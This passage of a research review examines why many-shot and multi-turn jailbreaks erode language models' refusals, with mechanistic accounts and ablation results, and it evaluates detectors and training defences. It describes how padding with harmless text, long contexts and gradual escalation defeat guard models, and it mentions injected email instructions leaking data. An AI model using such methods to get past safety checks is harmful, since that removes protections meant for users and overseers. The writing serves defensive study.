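Only the first two comparisons show that format itself affects responses to harmful requests, and the evidence for both comes mostly from small open models. The form with required fields shows that format affects honesty. In the multiple-choice study, the second format comes closest to testing format alone because it adds the options without telling the model to choose one. It raised the English rate by at most 11 points in the nine commercial models, but from 5.0% to 55.7% in Qwen3-8B. Even this format added harmful text in the options as well as a layout. The larger increases in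 the commercial models came with instructions to choose or explain, and the results from *The Compliance Trap* also come from an instruction.

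## Why do models continue patterns that their training opposes?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model keeps its earlier tendency to continue patterns. Researchers have proposed four accounts of how examples in the context can bring that tendency back. Under the first, parts of the network copy what followed similar text earlier in the context. Under the second, each example is evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking. Under the third, reading the examples acts as a temporary form of training. Under the fourth, parts of the network that continue text compete with parts that refuse. These accounts work at different levels of detail, so more than one could be correct.

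None of these accounts explains all the behaviour found in experiments. The Bayesian account, which treats examples as evidence, best explains why adding examples increases their effect. The causal evidence comes mostly from ordinary tasks, yes-or-no questions or a single type of attack, not from long runs of harmful demonstrations.

### Heads that copy earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and combines their information in proportion to those weights.

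Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied heads that complete repeated sequences in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to predict "sat":

1. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
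2. When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the position that "cat" preceded, which is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The procedure works even on random tokens, so it does not depend on the model having met the phrase in training.

Exact copying cannot explain many-shot jailbreaking, because the final request differs from those in the examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the attention heads that do exact copying also complete looser patterns, where the earlier text only resembles the current text. In a many-shot prompt, the new harmful request would resemble the earlier ones, and the heads would continue the pattern with another compliant answer.

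"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training. Induction heads formed at the same time as the models' use of context sharply improved, and changing the network's design shifted the timing of both together. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. The paper describes its evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

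One measure of in-context learning is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead gave 12 models ten examples of a task and tested them on a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the examples. Adding that output to a model's computation can make it perform the task without any examples.

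Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads by replacing their output with its average value. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy substantially, while disabling induction heads that did not also act as function-vector heads hurt it about as little as disabling random heads. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so the copying that induction heads do may be a step toward the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved refusal.

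Copying wording and copying meaning also seem to be separate processes. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some induction heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words or concepts. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. This could be why Llama-3.1-8B copied the opening "Answer:" into most of its refusals, since a model may use different heads to repeat a format than to adopt the behaviour in the examples.

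Anil and colleagues worked out what a single head of this general kind would do with many examples. In their simplified model, each example leaves a summary at its end, the head averages the summaries, and the rest of the network uses only that average to answer the final request. As the number of examples *n* grows, random differences between them cancel out, and the expected probability of a harmful answer approaches a limit:

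P(*n*) ≈ P(limit) + *c*/*n*

Here *c* is a constant, which is negative if the probability rises toward its limit. The gap between the probability and its limit halves each time the number of examples doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Attention to the token that marks the start of the text could produce the same law, because that token's share of attention shrinks as examples accumulate.

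Anil and colleagues did not test this explanation in a real model, and its formula predicts faster convergence than they observed. The formula implies that about 97% of the gap at one example would have closed by 32 examples, yet Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies to violent or hateful requests rose steeply between 32 and 128 examples. The formula is an approximation for large *n*, so this poor fit does not refute the explanation.

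### Examples as evidence about the assistant

Bayesian inference updates the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied it to prompts in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They assume that a model learns many concepts, including different personalities, before safety training, and that the context shifts probability between them.

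Let *c* be a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one, and *c*′ any other. After some examples, the odds are

P(*c* | examples) / P(*c*′ | examples) = [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] × [P(examples | *c*) / P(examples | *c*′)]

The first ratio on the right is the starting odds. The second measures how much better the personality *c* explains the examples than the alternatives do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each example adds to the total. If all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. Earlier studies found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples:

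log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*

The model gives the answer that fits the personality with probability σ(log odds), using the same σ as in preference training. Here *b* is the starting log odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* is the discount, which is not the same as the slope of Anil and colleagues' power law. The term *am* covers direct changes to the model's activations and is zero in normal use.

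An invented example with *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5 shows what the formula predicts. The second row represents a model whose training has made the unwanted personality less likely at the start:

| Starting log odds | No examples | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = −6 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| *b* = −9 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

The probability stays low, rises quickly and then levels off. The lower starting point delays the rise without preventing it, so the probability reaches 50% at 81 examples instead of 36. This matches Anil and colleagues' finding that standard safety training mostly raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. They also cite Wolf and colleagues (2023), who showed theoretically that if language models do Bayesian inference, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of.

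Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and moral nihilism. The contexts held up to 128 examples. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it processed the text. This vector was the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The number *m* in the formula is the amount of the vector they added.

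The model needed fewer examples to show a trait when it was steered toward that trait, and more when it was steered away. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring the probability of the trait to 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

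Steering changes the model directly, so these results are causal evidence that activations and examples add together as the formula describes. They do not prove that the model carries out Bayesian inference, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and other processes could produce a similar S-shaped curve. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini, and very strong steering broke the pattern. All the main tests used one-word answers, which are much easier to shift than a refusal to write dangerous instructions.

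This account could explain why varied harmful examples had a broader effect on Claude 2.0 than examples on a single topic, and why harmful advice influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro more when it appeared as the model's own earlier replies than when it appeared as excerpts from documents. In both cases, the more effective examples are better evidence of how the assistant behaves.

Models also seem to infer who is speaking from the pattern of the text. Anil and colleagues replaced the role tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, and recorded a model's activations over a long prompt. The activations for the new labels gradually came to resemble those for the real user and assistant tags, even when the labels were reversed at the start. The finding is correlational, but it may explain why altering the role tags did so little to weaken the attack.

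### The refusal direction

The refusal direction that Pan and colleagues measured is calculated by the same subtraction as a steering vector, using harmful and harmless requests as the two sets of prompts. Bigelow and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this method to control whether models refuse. Pan and colleagues restored many of Llama's refusals, which fits this finding.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so the direction may combine the two. A shift away from the harmful side could mean either that the model no longer treats a request as harmful or that it still does but answers anyway.

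### Reading examples as a kind of training

Chen and colleagues, who proposed adding one refusal at the end of a prompt as a defence, measured how harmful demonstrations move these activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. They then plotted the activations in two dimensions chosen to capture the main differences among ordinary harmful and harmless requests.

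After one demonstration, the activations lay among those of harmful requests. They moved toward the harmless side with each increase in the number of demonstrations and were entirely on it after 16. This evidence is correlational, because Chen and colleagues did not change the activations directly to test whether compliance followed. The shift also does not determine by itself whether a model complies. Qwen still resisted most HarmBench requests after 32 or more demonstrations, although its activations in this test had crossed to the harmless side by 16.

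Chen and colleagues explain the shift by comparing reading the examples with fine-tuning on them. In fine-tuning, each example's gradient is used to find the direction of weight change that makes its answer more likely, and training moves the weights a small step in that direction. According to the theory of implicit optimisation, attention and the other parts of each layer produce a similar effect when they process the examples, but the stored weights do not change and the effect ends with the request.

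Let *Z* be the activations for the final request, *θ* the weights, *gᵢ* the gradient for example *i* and *η* the size of the step. If reading *N* examples acts like one averaged training step, the activations change by approximately

Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) Σ (∂*Z*/∂*θ*) *gᵢ*

Chen and colleagues say they prove that each example pushes the activations in the direction that fine-tuning on it would. But their derivation begins by defining the activations after the examples as those of a slightly retrained model. It therefore shows where such retraining would move the activations, not that reading examples is equivalent to retraining. For that equivalence, they rely on earlier work that rewrote the effect of context on a layer as a small change to the layer's weights. The approximation also holds only for small steps, while a successful attack changes behaviour a great deal.

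The theory is also unclear about how the number of examples affects the model. One of Chen and colleagues' equations adds up the gradients, so twice as many examples would push the model about twice as far, but the equation above averages them, so extra examples of the same kind would add nothing unless the step size grew.

Emergent misalignment can occur after either fine-tuning or examples in a prompt, which gives some support to the comparison with training. But the Bayesian account also predicts this, since both fine-tuning and prompt examples could make a generally harmful personality more likely.

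### Conversations that stay on the harmless side

Gradual pressure over several turns can also keep a model's activations on the harmless side. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft examined this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), using Llama-3-8B and a version of it with extra training to interrupt harmful output.

The researchers first trained classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using only the models' activations. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on single exchanges. The researchers took five conversations in which gradual escalation had succeeded, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it.

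As the researchers added turns, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of the same reply's tokens as harmful. Adding just one earlier turn usually produced the largest drop. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share labelled harmful rose again in every case.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that no single message contains enough harmful context to move the model out of the harmless region. This would fit Salmani and Lewis's finding that a persistent user's messages became safer over time while the assistant's replies became less safe.

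Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests on the role of the assistant's replies. Putting the whole conversation into one user message, with no assistant tags, made almost no difference. Blocking the model's access to its earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, which suggests that the user's messages often mattered more. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful text had more influence when it appeared as the model's own replies. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the tags but kept the form of a conversation.

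The evidence is limited to five conversations and two versions of one model, and the researchers did not change the activations to test their effect. They also acknowledge that their classifiers may have detected some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations, rather than the model's representation of harm.

### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the competing parts in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using an attack that encourages a model to continue existing text. They swapped the activations of one attention head at a time between an ordinary prompt and the attack prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Only a few heads had a large effect, mainly in the middle and later layers.

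They then switched off each important head during the attack. If the attack succeeded more often, they called it a safety head. If the attack succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. In Llama, they also amplified groups of these heads. These are the attack's success rates on three public sets of harmful requests:

| Change to Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
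|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads off | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads at five times strength | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads at five times strength | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

This is causal evidence, and disabling random heads did not have the same effect. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that altering a small set of heads removed most refusals in Llama-3-8B, while altering random heads did not.

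The heads explain only part of the behaviour. Llama resisted about two-thirds of the AdvBench attacks even with three safety heads switched off, and switching off three continuation heads lowered attack success rates by only 5 to 14 percentage points. Amplifying a head fivefold puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. Deng and colleagues limited replies to 32 tokens, so they measured whether the model began to comply, not how harmful a full answer would have been.

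Safety heads had different functions in the two models. When Deng and colleagues asked Llama whether requests were harmful, it recognised 89.0% of the harmful ones normally and 51.5% with its safety heads switched off. Qwen recognised 97.1% with or without its safety heads, so those heads seem to control the refusal itself. A context could therefore weaken refusals by affecting the recognition of harm in one model and the decision to refuse in another.

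Deng and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts or long conversations. Their account would explain many-shot jailbreaking if added examples made the continuation heads more active or the safety heads less active, but they did not measure either effect.

### Attention to the model's own replies

Two studies of long conversations found that models rely heavily on their earlier replies, even when this makes their answers worse. Both studies measured task performance, not safety.

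*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines attention in models working through simulated tasks such as navigating a maze. Each token in a new reply attended more strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, so the tenth token tended to attend to the tenth token of each previous reply. The researchers call this conversational inertia. As the history grew, total attention to the model's earlier replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

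Removing history improved both models' scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 over eight tasks with its full history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the program periodically deleted everything except the latest round. GPT-4o mini gained less, from 64.6 with its full history to 71.1 with periodic deletion.

These tests show that a long history lowered performance, but not that attention to earlier replies caused this, because deleting the history also shortens the text and removes old mistakes. Wan and colleagues also trained the models to prefer the actions they would choose with a short history. In Qwen, this training reduced the matching-position attention by 11% and raised the score when the history was periodically deleted to 72.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised that score only from 59.2 to 59.8, and the score with the full history fell slightly.

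*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems in which the user supplied information in stages or corrected earlier details. In one example, the user changes a travel budget, but the model keeps its original plan for a hired car. For problems that the model could usually solve when given all the information at once, GPT-4o, used as a judge, attributed 70–90% of the wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies.

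The models' final answers, right or wrong, were very similar to their previous replies. The researchers read this as a sign of what they call contextual inertia, a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning regardless of its quality. But similarity is expected when the earlier reasoning was sound, and the researchers relied on one model to judge the causes of error.

If inertia affects safety, a model that has given part of a harmful answer should tend to continue, and a model that has refused should tend to keep refusing. In the multilingual conversations that Jordan cites, attacks rarely succeeded after an initial refusal, which fits the second prediction. But Claude Opus 5 complied with borderline requests more often after refusing a larger version, which contradicts it.

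### How well the accounts fit the behaviour

The accounts differ most on four results: harmful examples have a growing effect, shifts in verdicts level off early, models show recency bias, and harmless examples dilute harmful ones.

| Account | More examples, more effect | Verdict shift levels off early | Recency bias | Dilution | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy or average examples | Yes, up to a limit | Yes | Only if later examples get more weight | Yes | Causal for ordinary tasks |
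| Bayesian inference | Yes | Not in its basic form | No | Only with a change to the formula | Causal for yes-or-no questions |
| Implicit optimisation | Yes, if gradients add up | Yes, if gradients average | Not in the averaged form | Yes, if gradients average | Correlational |
| Continuation against safety heads | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Causal for one type of attack |

In Temkit's tests, fifty earlier judgements had no more effect than five. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian formula, which ties the answer directly to the personality. Under that formula, more evidence should keep moving the answer until it is nearly certain. Perhaps a few verdicts are enough to establish what kind of judge is speaking, and the merits of each item still affect the answer after that. This would not explain why fifty balanced judgements, which favour neither verdict, also caused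 large shifts in two small models.

An average does better here, since five examples already give a good estimate of it. But this also makes averaging a poor explanation for many-shot jailbreaking, where the rate of harmful replies was still rising after 128 examples.

The clearest gap in the simplified model from Anil and colleagues is that it gives every example equal weight, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Order made a large difference in three of the four models that Dai and Patel tested. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they added one example of a refusal to a many-shot prompt. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. These results show that position has a causal effect, but they do not identify the mechanism. Attention heads that give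 more weight to nearby text would produce the effect.

The Bayesian account of dilution depends on whether a harmless example is evidence about the assistant's safety. If safe and unsafe assistants would both answer a harmless question, the answer is not evidence for either, and adding more such examples should have no effect. This is consistent with the results for OLMo, where harmless examples had no significant effect. It does not explain why Llama and Gemma complied less when harmless examples were added.

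The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula could produce dilution if it depended on the total number of examples, including harmless ones. With *H* harmful examples and *B* harmless ones, the evidence would be *γH*(*H* + *B*)^(−*α*). Taking *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5 again, 16 harmful examples alone give 16/√16 = 4. Adding 48 harmless ones reduces this to 16/√64 = 2, while 64 harmful examples alone give 64/√64 = 8. The evidence in this version grows with harmful examples and shrinks with harmless ones, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test it, because every example in their contexts showed the same trait.

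## How can a harmful pattern in the context be detected?

Many services screen text with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Developers train most guard models on short texts and usually apply them to one message or a few recent ones, so these models can miss a harmful pattern spread over a long context.

Different detection methods work on different kinds of pattern. In one test, guard models that checked long prompts piece by piece caught every many-shot jailbreak, but this method works only if some pieces look harmful by themselves. Detectors that follow a whole conversation or agent history can find harm that no single message reveals, but some raise many false alarms and others have had little testing. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations need little compute and did well in tests, but hardly any of those tests involved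 repeated examples.

### Why checking each message is not enough

A message that would be harmless on its own can be harmful because of what came before it. Some of the safe-looking messages in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations may have been harmful in this way.

The same problem arises with agents' actions. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches medical records for patients with Huntington's disease and then emails the list to a doctor. Both actions are routine, but together they can leak private data. A filter that checks one action at a time can miss this.

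In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the harmful demonstrations are openly harmful, but the length of the prompt makes them hard to detect. A guard model that reads the whole prompt at once has to find them among everything else. Harmless text around them makes this harder, as it did for Llama Guard 4 when Kim and colleagues batched harmful questions with harmless ones.

### Guard models on long texts

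Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured this effect on 13 open guard models, two of which they ran in both a strict and a loose setting. They took short harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety test sets and surrounded each with Wikipedia text, making total lengths of about 250 to 32,000 words. The detection rate is the share of harmful samples that a model flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that it flagged. These are the results for five of the models:

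| Guard model | Detection, 250 words | Detection, 4,000 words | Detection, 32,000 words | False alarms, 250 words | False alarms, 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

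Across all 15 versions, detection fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while false alarms barely changed. WildGuard's false alarms rose mainly because about 40% of its outputs at 32,000 words contained no readable verdict, which the researchers counted as errors. Detection also fell with other kinds of harmless text. When real chatbot conversations replaced the Wikipedia articles, the average detection rate of six guard models fell from 68.7% to 27.3%.

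Chen and colleagues also filled the context with copies of the harmful sample, to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, although length also had some effect. In six of the models, attention to the harmful sample when they made their decision was 3 to 5 times weaker at 32,000 words than at 250.

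One way to detect a harmful pattern in a long text is to split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if a guard model flags any piece. This method was tested on 320 many-shot prompts with six guard models. Without splitting, the models detected 73.6% of the prompts on average, and detection fell from 93.3% at the shortest length tested to 39.4% at the longest. With splitting, all six detected every prompt.

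One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard, detected only 10.6% of the many-shot prompts when the prompts were not split. It gave no readable verdict in 88.1% of cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations taking over its output. A guard model is a language model, so a long run of examples can disrupt it too.

Splitting a text takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. The method first runs the guard model on the full text and checks the pieces only if that verdict is "safe", so it reads most harmless texts at least twice. If a guard model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces and its errors were independent, a harmless text of 64 pieces would trigger a false alarm 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47% of the time.

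The many-shot test contained no harmless prompts, so its 100% detection rate doesn't show how often false alarms occur. Other tests included both harmful and harmless text and used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Splitting raised the average F1 score on the Wikipedia test from 64.9 to 82.0, out of 100. PolyGuard's score fell slightly on two sets of long replies. Splitting can only add alarms, so extra false alarms must have caused the fall.

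Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening the attention heads that focus most on harmful text. This takes little more computation than a normal check, but it raised average detection of many-shot prompts to only 79.8%.

Splitting also cannot find harm that exists only in the combination of pieces, such as the record search followed by the email.

### The course of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, examined how a conversation changes from message to message instead of looking for harmful words. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its words or meaning, which made the conversation a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. They then measured the path's length, its directness and how it changed over time. The data were 7,525 attacks, each up to eight turns long, in which one model gradually escalated its requests to another. About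 70% of the attacks succeeded.

Simple classifiers trained on these measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning they ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 99% of the time. However, the classifiers were mostly detecting the length of the conversation, because successful attacks ended as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for all eight turns.

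To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each one to six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best classifier then detected 68% of the successful attacks, and 32% of its alarms were correct. Since 21.9% of these conversations were successful attacks, the classifier must also have flagged about 40% of the failed attacks.

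They estimate how much of the original result came from length with a simple statistical model. It treats length and shape as independent clues and measures each by *d*′, the gap between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. In this model,

AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUROC of 0.99 gives a *d*′ of about 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74 for shape alone. The squares of independent clues add up, so length accounts for 3.35² − 0.74² out of 3.35², or about 95% of the squared total.

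The remaining signal appeared early. With only the first two turns, the classifier's AUROC was 0.61, while Llama Guard 4's was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The version of the classifier based on word counts did as well as the one based on meaning, so this monitor would need very little compute to run.

However, every conversation in the study was an attack. The path helped to predict whether an attack would succeed, but the study did not test whether the path can also distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary users is unknown.

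Hong and colleagues studied agent histories that did include harmless examples. Their detector, TRACE, has two parts. The first reads the full history and is trained to compress the evidence relevant to safety into 16 vectors. The second reads the full history again together with these vectors and estimates the probability that the history is unsafe. Another method, MAGE, keeps a short written memory and updates it after each step, so it must select what to keep before later steps show what matters.

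Hong and colleagues cut 200 long texts into paragraphs and ranked the paragraphs by relevance to a safety problem. They then built versions of increasing length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. As the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. This suggests that TRACE copes better when less relevant text dilutes the evidence. But the sorted texts don't resemble real agent histories, in which important evidence can appear anywhere.

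On ASSEBench, a public set of agent histories, TRACE detected 85–89% of the unsafe histories, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 70–81% for MAGE. Hong and colleagues do not give false-alarm rates for these runs, but the rates can be calculated for a supplementary run with Qwen3-4B. There, TRACE detected 77% of unsafe histories with false alarms on about 6% of safe ones, and MAGE detected 69% with false alarms on about 7%.

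TRACE still raises some false alarms, such as when a user asked an agent to set up a rule that would disarm the user's own home security system, and when an agent read a malicious file only to explain it. The cases it missed include the emailed patient list and one in which instructions hidden in an email led an agent to send someone's travel plans to a stranger.

TRACE took 183 milliseconds per history, compared with 167 for MAGE, but needed 32 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice MAGE's 17. It also read at most 32,000 tokens of history, less than many agents produce.

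### The model's internal activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations at a chosen layer and token for many labelled harmful and harmless texts. They then find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new text with activations *h*, the probe calculates

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

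Here *w* contains one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in preference training. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probability is about 82%. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. It needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and it does not change the model's weights.

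A probe is useful against jailbreaks only if the model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* gives evidence that models often do. The researchers compared activity along the refusal direction for ordinary harmful requests, which the models refused, with activity for successful attacks built from the same requests. The attacks suppressed some attention heads, mostly in the early layers, while others in the middle layers became more active.

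The signal still weakened under attack. In the middle layers, average activity fell to 56% of its level for ordinary harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B. Few attacks succeeded, so the analysis uses only 378 pairs of requests for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

The researchers then built a detector that needs no training and reads the most informative heads once, before the model replies. On ten public test sets, its average F1 score on Llama-3-8B was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard and 0.666 for Llama Guard 4. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.752. Its scores were generally lower on ToxicChat, which consists of real user conversations, ranging from 0.437 to 0.804 across seven models.

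Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, studied activations during the reply and found that the best place to read them was the assistant header, the short markup in the chat template that opens the assistant's turn. Their method temporarily copies the unfinished reply, adds the header to the end of the copy, and applies a linear probe to the activations there. If the probe detects harm, the system stops the reply.

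The "depth" in the title is the number of tokens the model has already written in one reply, not the length of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on the first 500 tokens of replies, then tested it by starting the assistant's reply with harmful text of up to 2,500 tokens. The probe detected nearly 100% of these replies at every length, in every model tested. At 500 tokens in Gemma-2-9B, it detected 99.7–100%, compared with 91–95% for Llama Guard 4. It also cut the average success rate of four types of automated jailbreak against Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

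The probe raised few false alarms, wrongly stopping between 0% and 1.8% of Gemma's replies on seven sets of ordinary questions and tasks, and 0.4% on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the text was. An ordinary guard model needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a reply of 10,000 tokens.

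A second version works without a probe. It inserts the header, lets the copy continue for up to 20 tokens, and stops the reply if the copy begins to refuse. With 100 tokens of harmful text already in its reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. This version raised its refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500 tokens. But it depends on the model's tendency to refuse, and it worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek model.

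In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped before the model began its reply and separated as the reply grew. The probe is therefore better at stopping a harmful reply than at screening the context that leads to one, and a few harmful tokens can reach the user before the reply is stopped. Using the probe requires access to the model's activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short contexts failed on long ones. Training on long contexts fixed much of this but cost more than ten times as much. The study did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

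### Which methods met repeated examples

Most of these studies did not test many-shot prompts:

| Method | Many-shot prompts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard models, whole text or pieces | Yes, with separate results | Harmful text hidden in harmless text |
| Path of the conversation | No | Gradual escalation over up to eight turns |
| TRACE | No | Agent histories with unsafe steps |
| Detector without training | Among the attacks used to study the heads, with no separate results | Ten public sets of harmful and harmless requests |
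| Probe at the assistant header | No | Replies that begin with harmful text, and automated jailbreaks |

The probe at the assistant header could in principle stop a harmful reply whatever its cause, including a many-shot prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. None of the studies tested runs of earlier verdicts either. A batch of mostly approved comments may contain no harmful text, so a guard model would have nothing to flag even if the batch had changed the standards of the model judging the comments.

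### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Harmful conversations are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It would catch 95 attacks a day and flag 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

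In general, if attacks make up a share *π* of conversations, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

If half of the conversations were attacks, 99% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. Scores from test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, like those for the detector without training, are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work in daily use.

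Some published false alarm rates are far higher than 1%. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks on medical chatbots, found that one classifier wrongly flagged 45% of harmless questions and a classifier based on Claude flagged 16%. In the invented service, a 16% rate would mean about 160,000 false alarms a day.

A second check can reduce false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a probe followed by a language model could match the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. In the invented service, the language model would read only the 10,094 flagged conversations instead of a million. If it had the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless conversations would remain flagged. In practice, some harmless conversations, such as a request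 to disarm one's own alarm, are likely to mislead both, so more than 100 would probably remain.

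## Can training stop models from following harmful examples?

A detector leaves the model unchanged, so any harmful pattern it misses still has its full effect. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests regardless of what the earlier examples show.

Training can teach a model to refuse after dozens of harmful demonstrations, with little loss of its other abilities. It is unclear whether this protection holds for hundreds of demonstrations, because the experiment that flattened the rise in harmful responses with more demonstrations tested only prompt lengths used in training.

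### Training that only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training raised the intercept and left the slope about the same, then trained directly against many-shot jailbreaking. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 demonstrations, whose questions and answers could each be harmful or harmless, and ended with a harmful or harmless request. They trained the model to respond harmlessly in all eight combinations, then tested it with up to 30 demonstrations.

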